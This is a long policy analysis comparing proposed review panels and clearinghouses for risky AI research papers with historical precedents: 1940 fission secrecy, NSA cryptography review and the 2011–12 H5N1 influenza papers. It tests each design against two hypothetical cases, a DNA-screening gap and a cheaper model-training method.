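Jordan would give every research institution its own committee, modelled on those that review work with genetically altered organisms. It would have at least seven members, including experts in AI and one person from outside the institution, and would review projects before they began. Its application form would include a plan for publishing the results and a declaration about dual use. The riskiest projects would go to a federal committee, which Congress would have to authorize. Only the federal committee would be a fully shared body. The system would depend on government rules, whereas most of the other proposals describe voluntary arrangements.

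Jordan sorts AI systems into four risk groups by how badly they could interfere with human abilities and welfare and by whether countermeasures exist. The lowest group includes software that adjusts a game to the player, and the highest includes a superintelligent system that could escape human control. The groups would help a committee spend its time on serious cases, but they are hard to apply to misuse. For example, a cheap training method doesn't interfere with anyone's abilities by itself, and its danger depends on what other people later train with it.

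The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), which draws on two public workshops, suggests outside expert panels and a scoring system for deciding which papers need them. Each peer reviewer would list a paper's risks, multiply each risk's seriousness by a likelihood score from 0 to 5, and add the results. The journal or conference would average the reviewers' totals. A paper above a threshold might go to the outside experts, face stricter conditions or be rejected at once.

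Averaging reviewers' scores could hide the papers that a panel most needs to see. If one of four reviewers recognizes a serious danger and gives a paper 40 points, while the others miss it and give none, the average is only 10. A paper with many trivial risks could easily score higher. Sending a paper to the panel whenever any reviewer gives it a high score would be safer, though it would produce more false alarms.

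The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also wants a public list of rejected papers and the reasons for each rejection, so that outsiders can look for bias. Its concern about gatekeeping is reasonable, particularly as it affects researchers in countries with few papers at the main conferences. But for papers rejected as too dangerous, the list would be a guide to hazardous ideas. An entry that gave only the field and the general type of risk would be safer, though less useful for detecting unfair decisions.

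The institute also worries that strict rules could drive risky research onto a "black market", where nobody would scrutinize it. It responds that most AI researchers work for universities or companies and need respected publications for their careers. This seems right for people who want to hide their work entirely, but is less convincing for authors who can post a rejected paper as a preprint under their own names and still receive credit.

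The Partnership on AI recommends that conferences and journals have experts from several disciplines separately review papers that are good enough to accept but that somebody has flagged as a significant risk. The experts would first look for a way to publish the work in some form, for example by removing details or giving the code only to vetted people. A shared database of reviewers could help conferences find the right specialists, although reviewers from outside AI might not have employers willing to pay for their time.

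It also warns conferences against judging a paper's danger only by what its authors say about it. If candid authors had their papers rejected, others would learn to leave out the worst risks. Any panel that relies on authors to disclose hazards has the same problem. Reviewers would need to look for hazards themselves, and authors would need some assurance that admitting a danger would not affect how reviewers judged the quality of their work.

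The same white paper suggests exploring a national advisory body like the US one for biosecurity, but notes that AI research would need equivalents in other countries. It also lists features that might call for closer scrutiny, such as a technique that makes some activity possible on a vastly larger scale. Unlike Jordan's risk groups, this last feature would probably identify the training method in case B.

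Wasil and colleagues propose that each laboratory initially set up its own Catastrophic Risk Review Board, with at least one member from its technical safety, governance and security teams. They suggest that an outside organization could manage the review later. The board would recommend full publication, partial publication or none, and each laboratory would decide whether the recommendations were binding. Members would consider the company's interests as well as catastrophic risk, which is understandable inside a company but would be out of place on a shared panel.

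Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that an internal reviewer might keep quiet for fear of retaliation if the company's leaders were eager to publish. A reviewer employed elsewhere would have less to fear, which is one of the better arguments for moving the review outside the company.

They estimated that board members would skim abstracts to rule out most papers and would probably choose only 3 to 10 major decisions for full review at the publication rates of the time. If that is a yearly figure for one laboratory, a panel serving ten similar laboratories might have 30 to 100 full reviews a year, which seems manageable with a small staff. A panel open to the whole field would have to sort through far more papers to find the dangerous ones.

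The table compares the six designs. It shows how few of them have people from several organizations reading manuscripts before release.

| Proposal | What it reviews | Who reviews it | Who decides | Shared between organizations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Requests to use a model | At least three board members, one from the developer | The developer | Yes |
| Navaie | Proposals to withhold part of a safety study | The lead investigator, a safety reviewer and an outside expert | The committee | Usually, but perhaps not for a company's less important claims |
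| Jordan | Research projects before they begin | At least seven members, one from outside the institution | The local committee, with federal review of the riskiest projects | Mainly at the federal level |
| Montreal AI Ethics Institute | Papers above a risk threshold | Outside experts | Probably the journal or conference | Yes, though each publisher might have its own panel |
| Partnership on AI | Acceptable papers that carry a significant risk | Experts from several disciplines | The journal or conference | Yes, though each publisher might have its own panel |
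| Wasil and colleagues | A laboratory's most important papers and models | Its safety, governance and security staff | The laboratory's leaders, unless they make the advice binding | No, but an outside body could take over |

### Case A: the gap in DNA screening

In case A, Liang and colleagues' board could have helped if the university group had needed a developer's permission to use a sequence-design model. The researchers would have described their plan before running the experiment, and a reviewer who knew about DNA synthesis could have asked what they would do if the screen failed. The researchers might then have agreed in advance to warn the companies and delay the full paper. Early contact is valuable because a group that has already found the gap may be in a hurry to publish.

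If the group had used its own model or one that anyone can download, the board would never have heard of the project. The board also wouldn't help a group that made the discovery by accident halfway through an approved project, unless the terms of access required the researchers to come back to it.

Navaie's committee fits the case better once the group has its result. The code concerns AI safety research and must be read somewhat broadly to cover a biological screen, but the form is easy to complete. The possible misuse is specific, an expert in DNA synthesis can judge how likely it is, and the group can remove the dangerous sequences from the paper. It is also clear that the restriction should be reconsidered once the companies have updated their screens. Since everyone can see why the delay is necessary and when it should end, the lead investigator's vote would probably do little harm.

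The committee decides what to withhold, but the procedure doesn't make anyone responsible for warning the synthesis companies. Without a warning, the delay would achieve almost nothing. The expert on the committee might know whom to contact, or the group might have to find out for itself.

The public log could also alert attackers to a gap in screening, for example if an entry stated that the committee had withheld sequences until companies updated their screens. A vaguer entry, such as "biological data", would be safer but would give outsiders little basis for an objection. The committee could instead delay the entry until the companies had fixed the gap. Navaie doesn't provide for such a delay, which would need a firm time limit so that researchers could not use it to keep a restriction secret indefinitely.

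### Case B: the cheaper training method

Case B is harder for both designs. Liang and colleagues' board has nothing to review unless the team shares the method in stages. The team could invite proposals from researchers who wanted to use it, for example to study how well safeguards work on cheaply trained models. Board members could then judge each applicant and purpose separately, which is easier than predicting everything the public might do with it.

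But they would be choosing the first few users, while the question in case B is whether everyone should have the method. Liang and colleagues suggest that wider release should depend on conditions such as the passage of time and success in a safety test. A model can be tested for safety, but it's hard to see an equivalent test for a training method that could produce almost any model. The board might end up granting access to one group after another until enough people knew the method that formal publication made no difference.

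Navaie's committee would probably never meet, because the code applies to claims about safety and the method is a way to build more capable models cheaply. Even if a conference extended the procedure to all AI research, the committee would meet only if the team wanted a restriction, and most teams with a major advance in training would want to publish it.

If a worried lead investigator called a committee anyway, its members could name some possible abusers but could do little more than guess at the scale and harm. Removing a few details might not help if the basic idea was enough for a skilled group. Setting a date to reconsider the restriction, say in six months, would complete the form, but waiting would have little purpose if there were no defence to prepare.

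A strict committee would therefore refuse the restriction and the team would publish, which may well be the right result. A more cautious committee could approve the six-month restriction and then have to decide again when it ended. The only new evidence would be whether another team had published the method in the meantime.

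## Clearinghouses that assess sensitive manuscripts

A manuscript clearinghouse is a permanent office to which authors or editors send papers that may be dangerous to publish. Its staff find suitable assessors, collect their opinions and advise the sender whether to publish the paper in full, delay it or leave something out. They can also pass the details to people who need them, such as the maker of a faulty product.

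A clearinghouse keeps a record of everything it has received, unlike a panel that meets for one paper. This could help with the cheaper training method in case B. A committee deciding whether to extend a six-month delay would know only whether another team had published the method, while a clearinghouse would also know whether another team had submitted it and was still waiting.

### Two proposals for AI

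Ovadya and Whittlestone asked funders to support something close to a clearinghouse. It would identify groups with the right expertise, arrange for them to assess research when its authors asked, and perhaps pay them for the work. AI researchers may be unable to judge a hazard themselves. Someone who builds a voice-cloning system, for example, may know very little about telephone fraud. Ovadya and Whittlestone also thought that better release procedures could make research more open, because organizations were already deciding on their own to withhold results. They did not specify who would run the service or what would happen if an author rejected its advice.

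*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) proposes a central state agency for AI, comparable to the authorities responsible for nuclear energy or environmental protection. The agency would monitor new technology, manage the release of dangerous findings, keep some of them classified and educate the public about the risks. Classifying research goes well beyond giving advice, and would run into legal limits on blocking publication in advance. The proposal is only a paragraph long and doesn't explain how papers would reach the agency.

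Until such an agency exists, Hagendorff would leave the job to researchers, their institutions, journal editors and independent committees. An editor could ask for staged or delayed publication instead of rejecting a paper. But companies do much of the research and needn't send it to a journal, and anybody can post a preprint. According to Hagendorff, mathematicians who were asked whether they would publish an algorithm that could break encryption typically said they would put it online immediately, because they had every right to. Authors who hold back their work lose recognition, and Hagendorff thinks the field would need some way to compensate them.

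American physicists faced both problems, reaching every outlet and protecting authors' credit, when they tried to keep nuclear research from Germany.

### Szilard's appeal for silence, 1939

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. This chain reaction can drive a power station or a bomb. In January 1939, when news of the discovery of fission reached New York, nobody had yet shown that the extra neutrons existed. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted to keep any proof of them secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what happened from the physicists' letters and later interviews.

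On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was one of only two then looking for neutrons released by fission. He explained that a cable might follow if scientists in New York agreed on secrecy. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. When no cable arrived, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

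The Columbia physicists had meanwhile found the same thing and sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review*. Szilard wanted to stop publication. Fermi thought secrecy was wrong but agreed to follow the majority, and asked the journal to wait. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to one of Joliot's colleagues. Authors would submit papers as usual, so they could prove who was first, but journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

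Many people agreed, including two leading British physicists, a rival group in Washington and, despite strong doubts, Niels Bohr. Joliot's group refused. They disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and feared losing money for research on nuclear power if others published first. They also expected copies to reach Germany anyway. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group, and Weart thinks the French might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. A news release had wrongly credited the Washington group with finding the neutrons first, which convinced the French that the secret was already out.

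The Columbia physicists then published their papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Joliot's group alone had ended an agreement that most of the others accepted. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the group was protecting its own interests as well as acting on a different view of the danger.

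### The fission committee, 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German physicists stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to arrange secrecy and suggested paying young physicists extra, since withholding a paper could harm their careers. In April 1940 an admiral attending the committee replied that the scientists could censor themselves if they wished.

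Some physicists had already held back their work. Szilard had asked *Physical Review* to hold his calculations for a nuclear reactor, and Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, had held back his doctoral thesis when it was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping this secret, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked him to. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn the common form of uranium into a new element, now known as plutonium, that would be suitable for further fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper.

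On 15 June, however, *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson that reported the first step of Turner's process. McMillan and Abelson had not seen the connection with fission. This is an example of the composition problem, because anyone who also had Turner's theory could learn much more from the experiment, but no committee was yet working to compare the two. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

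Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had by then proposed such a committee to the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official account of the bomb project, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Breit chaired the subcommittee on uranium, which worked as follows:

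1. An editor who was unsure about a paper sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through the chairman of the main committee.
2. Breit usually posted it to the other members, who considered whether the journal should print it.
3. Breit told the editor the result.
4. If the members thought the paper was sensitive, it went only to a limited number of researchers.

The scheme was voluntary, but within a few weeks it covered all American fission research. Smyth called it very successful. It still formally existed in June 1945, although editors had almost stopped sending it manuscripts because most physicists had joined secret war work. Since most authors soon had other reasons not to publish, the committee didn't have to restrain large numbers of them for five years.

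Breit told journal editors that he expected the withheld papers to appear eventually, in a book or elsewhere, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and their colleagues submitted two papers on the discovery of plutonium in January and March 1941, and *Physical Review* printed them in April 1946 (APS News, *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published*, 2024). Seaborg and McMillan still received credit for the work, sharing a Nobel Prize for it in 1951. Delaying publication was a bigger risk for Anderson because he was a student.

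There was no agreed procedure for releasing the papers. In March 1946 the journal's editor, John Tate, forwarded 18 withheld letters and articles for publication and gave the president of the American Physical Society a chance to object. The president replied three weeks later that further delay would harm research, but suggested asking Richard Tolman, who had led the bomb project's committee on declassification. Tolman answered that the papers belonged to their authors and that Tate had no legal duty to consult anyone, but that asking the official now in charge would be prudent. By the time Tate wrote to Tolman, it was probably too late to stop publication of some of the papers. A clearinghouse for AI would need to decide in advance who can end a delay.

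The effect of the secrecy is hard to judge. German scientists wrongly concluded in 1940 that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and Weart suggests that publishing Fermi and Anderson's measurement could conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) disputes the idea that a measurement error led Germany to give up on graphite, the form of carbon used in reactors. The German samples contained too much boron to be practical, while the Americans could make theirs from exceptionally pure petroleum coke. Publishing the measurement might still have encouraged German scientists to look for purer graphite, though this is a weaker claim than Weart's.

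The committee could work partly because nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office. The American Physical Society's *Physical Review records, 1940-1947* also list Breit as an editor of Tate's journal. Another reason was that the physicists agreed on who the enemy was. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, before the German advance through France.

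Relying on reviewers who were colleagues and trusted one another had drawbacks. In Weart's interview *Gregory Breit* (1975), Breit recalled that the members had no official clearance and that some people's prejudice against Szilard kept him off the committee. This excluded the physicist who had thought about the danger longest. Breit also remembered describing the subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid drawing attention to uranium.

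### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects the government's secret communications and breaks foreign codes. In the 1970s, university researchers began to develop powerful encryption methods. The agency worried that publication would help foreign governments strengthen their codes or attack American ones. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the dispute that followed.

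In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting privately, warned an engineering society that papers at its conference might break arms export law. When George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device, the government issued a secrecy order and threatened him with two years in prison if he disclosed how the device worked. It withdrew the order in 1978 after protests.

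In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers but rejected it, partly because they had no security clearance and couldn't judge for themselves how much secrecy was necessary. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

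Under the plan they recommended, authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly with any proposed changes, deletions or delays, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five government appointees, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers would have to accept the outcome.

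Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that basic research would be hard to separate from knowledge that people could apply directly to working systems, that a voluntary system could be the first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA could use the group's report to argue for government controls. The first objection applies equally to AI, where a general method may have thousands of uses.

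By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It considered only two of them a risk to national security, and in both cases it reached an agreement with the authors that satisfied everyone. This suggests that a voluntary reviewer can show restraint, although authors may have withheld from review the papers they most expected to cause trouble. The agency's main fear was still that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, could slip through and do serious damage. Its review ran alongside the journal's, so a paper could be circulating before the agency had finished reading it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, routinely sent its cryptography papers to the NSA and to outside colleagues on the same day.

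Wallerstein doubted that the system would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. Dangerous papers were rare, and the NSA had the technical skill to recognize them because it used cryptography itself. Businesses needed strong encryption to protect themselves from fraud, and Wallerstein noted that too much secrecy could therefore damage national security too. The NSA was not an obvious choice to weigh those interests, because it also broke codes and so had a stake in the decision.

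A 1989 dispute shows that a reviewer's objection has little effect once copies of a paper are circulating. It seems to have been unrelated to the study group's procedure. Xerox held back a paper on encryption by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle. According to *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (1989), Xerox officials insisted that the NSA had asked them not to publish, but the agency had no record of a review. A colleague who had read the paper for Merkle gave it to the programmer John Gilmore because restricting it seemed wrong. Gilmore released it online in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (1989) and pointed out that no law prevented this.

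### Would it work for case B?

The two precedents depended on conditions that the cheaper training method mostly fails to meet.

| Condition | Fission, 1940 | Cryptography, 1980–82 | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few routes to publication | One journal's office saw nearly every important US paper | A small field with fewer than 100 papers a year | Anyone can post a preprint |
| Agreement on whom to exclude | Nazi Germany | Foreign governments | Criminals, perhaps, but they could read anything the public can |
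| Someone who can use the secret | Other fission researchers, and later the bomb project | The NSA | Mainly companies that train models |
| Reviewers whom authors trust | Fellow physicists | A competent agency with its own interests | Experts, many of them working for competitors |
| Dangerous papers that are easy to recognize | Usually, but not by McMillan and Abelson | Yes, for the NSA | No, because cheaper training is a normal research goal |

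The first difficulty is getting the paper. Breit could rely on editors, but a team with a cheaper training method might post its paper online before any editor had seen it. The clearinghouse would have to persuade the team to submit the paper first, and the team would probably see its method as a success rather than a hazard. Asking everyone who works on efficient training to submit their papers would bring in this one, but also a lot of harmless work.

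The number of papers matters less if somebody sorts them first. In 2023 NeurIPS alone received over 130 times as many submissions as Wallerstein says cryptographers published in a year, but its reviewers flagged only 76 main-track papers for their potential applications and impact. Having three people assess each one would produce 228 reports, which a small office could arrange if it had money to pay the assessors. But the flagged papers might not include the one in case B.

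If the team does submit the manuscript, the clearinghouse could ask one specialist to check that the saving is real and others to consider who would use it. The review would need to finish before the preprint appeared, or it would have the same weakness that worried the NSA. A short deadline would make waiting more acceptable. When the US National Science Foundation funded the cryptographer Leonard Adleman in 1980, it required him to submit any results that might need classification before publishing them, but allowed only 60 days for the review. The same limit would be reasonable here, though in AI a team could lose its claim to be first even in two months. A dated receipt like the one in Weisskopf's plan would help protect that claim if conferences and employers recognized it.

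It is harder to decide what to do with a paper that worries the assessors. In 1940 the committee could send a withheld paper to people who would use it against a common enemy. A withheld training method would be most useful to AI companies, and sharing it with only a few of them would give them a large commercial advantage. If the clearinghouse shared it with nobody, everyone would lose the benefit and the delay would not help any defenders.

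Szilard argued that if the Columbia group kept its results private, Joliot, who had refused to join, would eventually have to cooperate, because Columbia could read the French papers while the French couldn't read Columbia's. Sharing unpublished methods among members might draw AI laboratories into a clearinghouse in the same way. But in case B, a closed group of laboratories could then train powerful models cheaply while everyone else paid the full price, which is the concentration of power that critics of restriction fear.

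The clearinghouse would be most useful in case B if several teams submitted the method. Once a second paper arrived, the staff would know that the method probably wouldn't stay secret for long, even if the first team held it back. They could ask both teams for permission to put them in touch, so that neither had to guess what the other would do, as Szilard had to guess about Joliot. If three or four teams had the method, the staff should usually advise them to publish.

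Case A suits a clearinghouse much better, because the DNA-synthesis companies can use the withheld information and the delay can end once they have a patch. An office that already knew whom to contact at each company could save the university group weeks. Biology has a standing board that has advised on sensitive manuscripts, most famously two papers on influenza, though in that case there was no patch to wait for.

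## The biosecurity board and the influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on biological research that people could misuse. In December 2011 it recommended leaving key details out of two papers on bird flu. In March 2012, after a second review, it recommended publishing the findings of both. Neither recommendation was binding on the journals. The case is probably the best-documented modern test of an advisory body for hazardous research, because the board published its votes and the reasons given by both the majority and the minority.

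### The board and its powers

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, provides the board's staff. Under the April 2024 charter, posted on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the US health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members, whose expertise can range from microbiology and veterinary medicine to law enforcement and scientific publishing. Eight government departments and offices also send nonvoting representatives.

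An NIH employee approves every board meeting and its agenda. Under its charter, the board is expected to meet about three times a year and has a budget for a fifth of one staff member's time. It therefore resembles a review panel that meets when the government wants advice more than a clearinghouse with permanent assessors.

### The advice to leave out details

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that is dangerous to people but spreads poorly among them. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin each reported altered forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how influenza might spread among people. Fouchier submitted his paper to the journal *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. NIH funded both studies.

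NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains why the board wanted the main result published. Scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and evidence that it could warned of a possible pandemic. But the full papers might help someone make such a virus. The board therefore recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would directly enable misuse. In Ovadya and Whittlestone's terms, it accepted an attention hazard to limit a data hazard.

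NIH agreed with this advice. The recommendation was not binding, but both journals held off publishing, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that the journals had agreed in principle to remove the details, but only if the US government developed a way to share them with people who needed them.

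The government still had no such system in March 2012. The board mentioned complex questions, many of them legal, but did not say which had caused the delay. Researchers and health officials around the world had a legitimate use for the details, so somebody would have had the difficult task of deciding which of them to trust and how to stop the information from spreading further. Without such a system, a redacted paper would have kept the details from people tracking the virus as well as from potential attackers.

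### The World Health Organization meeting and the second review

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) held a technical meeting about the two studies, where Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. The participants supported full publication, according to the medical news site MDedge. Paul Keim, who chaired the US board and attended the meeting, was reportedly disappointed with the result. Both authors then revised their papers.

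The US health department called the board back for a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March. Members read the revised papers and questioned the authors. They also heard from public health officials, influenza specialists, journal editors and security experts, and considered unpublished data on how the virus was spreading in nature.

The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, after some scientific clarifications. It also advised Fouchier not to add information that could help someone make a more dangerous virus.

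The table compares the majority and minority views on Fouchier's paper.

| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse the paper soon? | Probably not, because the altered virus did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because the altered virus seemed able to spread through the air and about as dangerous as the original |
| Would the details help public health? | They might improve the monitoring of outbreaks and the choice of vaccines | Perhaps eventually, but the virus might evolve differently in nature, and existing monitoring could not detect such a strain quickly enough |
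| Would secrecy harm international cooperation? | Yes, other countries might think the United States was withholding useful health information | Cooperation mattered, but the benefits of publishing were unlikely to come soon |

The members disagreed about how much risk to accept and about the scientific question of how dangerous the virus was. They reached opposite conclusions on that question even though they had read the same paper and questioned its author.

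The board had good reason to reconsider when it received new evidence. But some of that evidence was clarification from the authors, so a review body should try to settle such questions with them before advising anyone to withhold a paper.

Both papers came out in 2012 and prompted a series of new rules for research on dangerous pathogens. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reviews the history of these rules.

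### Osterholm's complaint and the official reply

Michael Osterholm, who headed an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six members who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, though he had voted to publish Kawaoka's. On 12 April he sent a six-page letter of complaint to Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy.

Osterholm wrote in a letter that the agenda and choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought they gave members a one-sided picture of the risks and benefits. The letter appears in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*, a report by the news service of CIDRAP, Osterholm's own centre. *Science* and *Nature* received copies the next day, though Osterholm said he had not leaked the letter, according to MDedge.

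Patterson replied on 25 April and denied that NIH had planned the agenda to achieve a particular result, KFF Health News reported in *NIH Responds To Criticism Over Handling Of Controversial Bird Flu Studies* (2012). According to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she answered the letter point by point. She said Osterholm had misunderstood some of what happened and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance.

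It is hard to say who was right, partly because the meeting was closed. NIH had accepted the advice in December to redact both papers, so it did not oppose restriction at first. According to the board's report, members heard from security experts, but the report doesn't show how much time the experts had or whether anyone made a strong case against publication.

The agenda probably didn't decide the vote on Kawaoka's paper, which even Osterholm supported. The vote on Fouchier's paper was closer, and would have gone the other way if four of the twelve members in the majority had changed their minds. If the speakers did present a one-sided case, they could have misled several members in the same way, and a majority vote would not have corrected that.

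### Timing, access and sponsorship

The biosecurity board said in 2012 that no specific guidelines existed for deciding whether to conduct or publish experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and it was working out much of the procedure during the dispute. The Partnership on AI nevertheless named biosecurity in its white paper as one of the fields that had established norms for publishing high-risk research.

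The board also thought that researchers and funders should deal with such risks early, before a paper was ready for publication. By then the laboratories had finished the experiments, and the journals and the board had copies of the results. The members could still recommend limiting the spread of the details, but it was too late to recommend a safer experiment. On 29 March, the first day of the board's second meeting, the government announced a policy of looking for these risks throughout federally funded research. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026) is similarly meant for reviewing proposals before anyone funds them.

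Early review would not catch an accidental discovery in case A unless the funder required researchers to report unexpected hazards. In case B, the team might not need a grant, and an AI company can usually pay for its own research. A review body that relied on funding applications would miss much of the work it was meant to examine.

The failure to share the withheld details is just as relevant to AI. A review body that recommends redacting a paper needs a custodian ready to hold the redacted part and check who may read it. The body should also know who those readers are, which would be much easier in case A than in case B.

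The problem behind Osterholm's complaint would exist even if Patterson was right. NIH had paid for both studies and organized the meeting that reviewed them. Its officials could have acted fairly and still failed to convince the losing side that they had. Excluding board members with conflicts of interest would not solve this, because the conflict was NIH's. A separate body should choose the speakers and set the agenda.

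In July 2014 NIH told 11 of the board's 23 members by email that their service was ending. They included nearly everyone who had taken part in the H5N1 debate, according to Reuters' *U.S. officials purge biosafety board in midst of anthrax crisis*. NIH called this routine turnover of members whose terms it had renewed several times. That may be true, but the board lost most of its experience with sensitive papers at once. Staggered terms, which the 2024 charter provides for, would reduce that risk if the government filled vacancies on time.

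The Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) proposes a fully independent system for overseeing the safety and security of biological research. Under such a system, a sponsor could leave the review to someone else and still play a useful role by refusing to fund a project or attaching conditions to a grant.

### US review of hazardous biology in late 2026

The board's current status is uncertain. In September 2026 its web page still showed the charter filed on 7 April 2024, which was due to expire after two years unless the government renewed it. The page listed only five voting members and no meetings since November 2024. The health department closed 75 of its 273 advisory committees in 2025, but Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* doesn't list the board among them. Federal law still requires the board to exist.

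The board's unfinished work is closely related to AI. The government had asked it how to reduce the risks of computer models that could help design dangerous biological agents. The assignment covered the publication of results and preprints, as well as controlled access to models and data. The board's page listed no report on the subject, and the government has since replaced the 2024 policy on which the assignment was based.

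In 2025, Executive Order 14292 suspended federally funded research that might involve "dangerous gain-of-function" work, which broadly means giving a biological agent properties that make it more dangerous. The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, permanently banned federal funding for such work. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who supports the ban, argues in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

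Projects that might cross the line, but are not clearly prohibited, go through a review:

1. Before applying for a grant, the researcher states in writing whether the project is prohibited or might be. If it might be, the researcher and a committee at the institution make an initial assessment of its risks and benefits.
2. If a federal agency is considering funding the project, they prepare a full assessment and a plan to prevent prohibited work.
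3. A single independent review body examines the documents and should send the agency a recommendation within 90 days.
4. The agency decides whether to fund the project.
5. If it does, the institution's committee checks the work at least once a year. The researcher must stop and notify the agency within 24 hours if the work may have become prohibited.

The review body can also check up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say their work raises no concern, which helps catch hazards they left out. Researchers who fail to report prohibited work could lose their current grants and be ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

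The new process moves review to an earlier stage. The review body may be independent of the researchers, but it is only partly separate from the agencies that fund them. Those agencies must set it up themselves by 18 October 2026. Its members will include government officials as well as outside specialists, and all must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest.

The policy does much less about publication. It only suggests that journals consider stricter review for manuscripts on potentially dangerous work. It creates no system for sharing sensitive details with vetted readers, which the board called a critical need in 2012. The ban doesn't cover privately funded research, and according to the policy, stopping that research would require further legislation. A hazardous paper from a private laboratory could therefore reach a journal with little more preparation than in 2011.

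Purely computational research is also outside the ban unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list. In case A, a group that designed sequences on a computer and tested them only against the screening software could probably continue. The White House science office plans to bring agencies together to monitor work that combines AI and biology, but this is not the same as reviewing a paper before publication.

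### RAND's case for objective criteria

Scientists disagree about whether the new policy is clear enough to apply consistently. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long supported stricter oversight, said it could prove either too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

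Much of the uncertainty comes from the definitions. The policy bans research with a "substantial risk" of producing one of seven dangerous outcomes if it could also cause serious harm to society. Research that "could potentially" produce the same outcomes can still receive funding after review. Two careful reviewers could easily put the same project in different categories. The policy also counts information hazards as a possible harm, so reviewers would have to judge what other people might do with the results.

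*A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from the research organization RAND, responds to two recent federal policies, probably the 2025 order and the July 2026 policy. It recommends that agencies use an objective, transparent process with defined criteria to decide what counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. Human experts or AI systems could then apply the same criteria to each proposal.

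Fixed criteria would give researchers a better idea of what to expect and make it easier to challenge an inconsistent decision. They could also make the review body less dependent on whoever chose its members or speakers. The main risk is that they wouldn't cover a new kind of hazard. The July policy deliberately replaced an older list-based approach with a broader judgement of risk, so reviewers would still need some freedom to refer an unusual project for closer examination.

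Clear criteria might not have ended the disagreement over Fouchier's paper. Even with an agreed rule to withhold any paper describing a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, the two sides would have disagreed about whether this virus met both conditions. They could at least have identified the evidence needed to resolve that disagreement.

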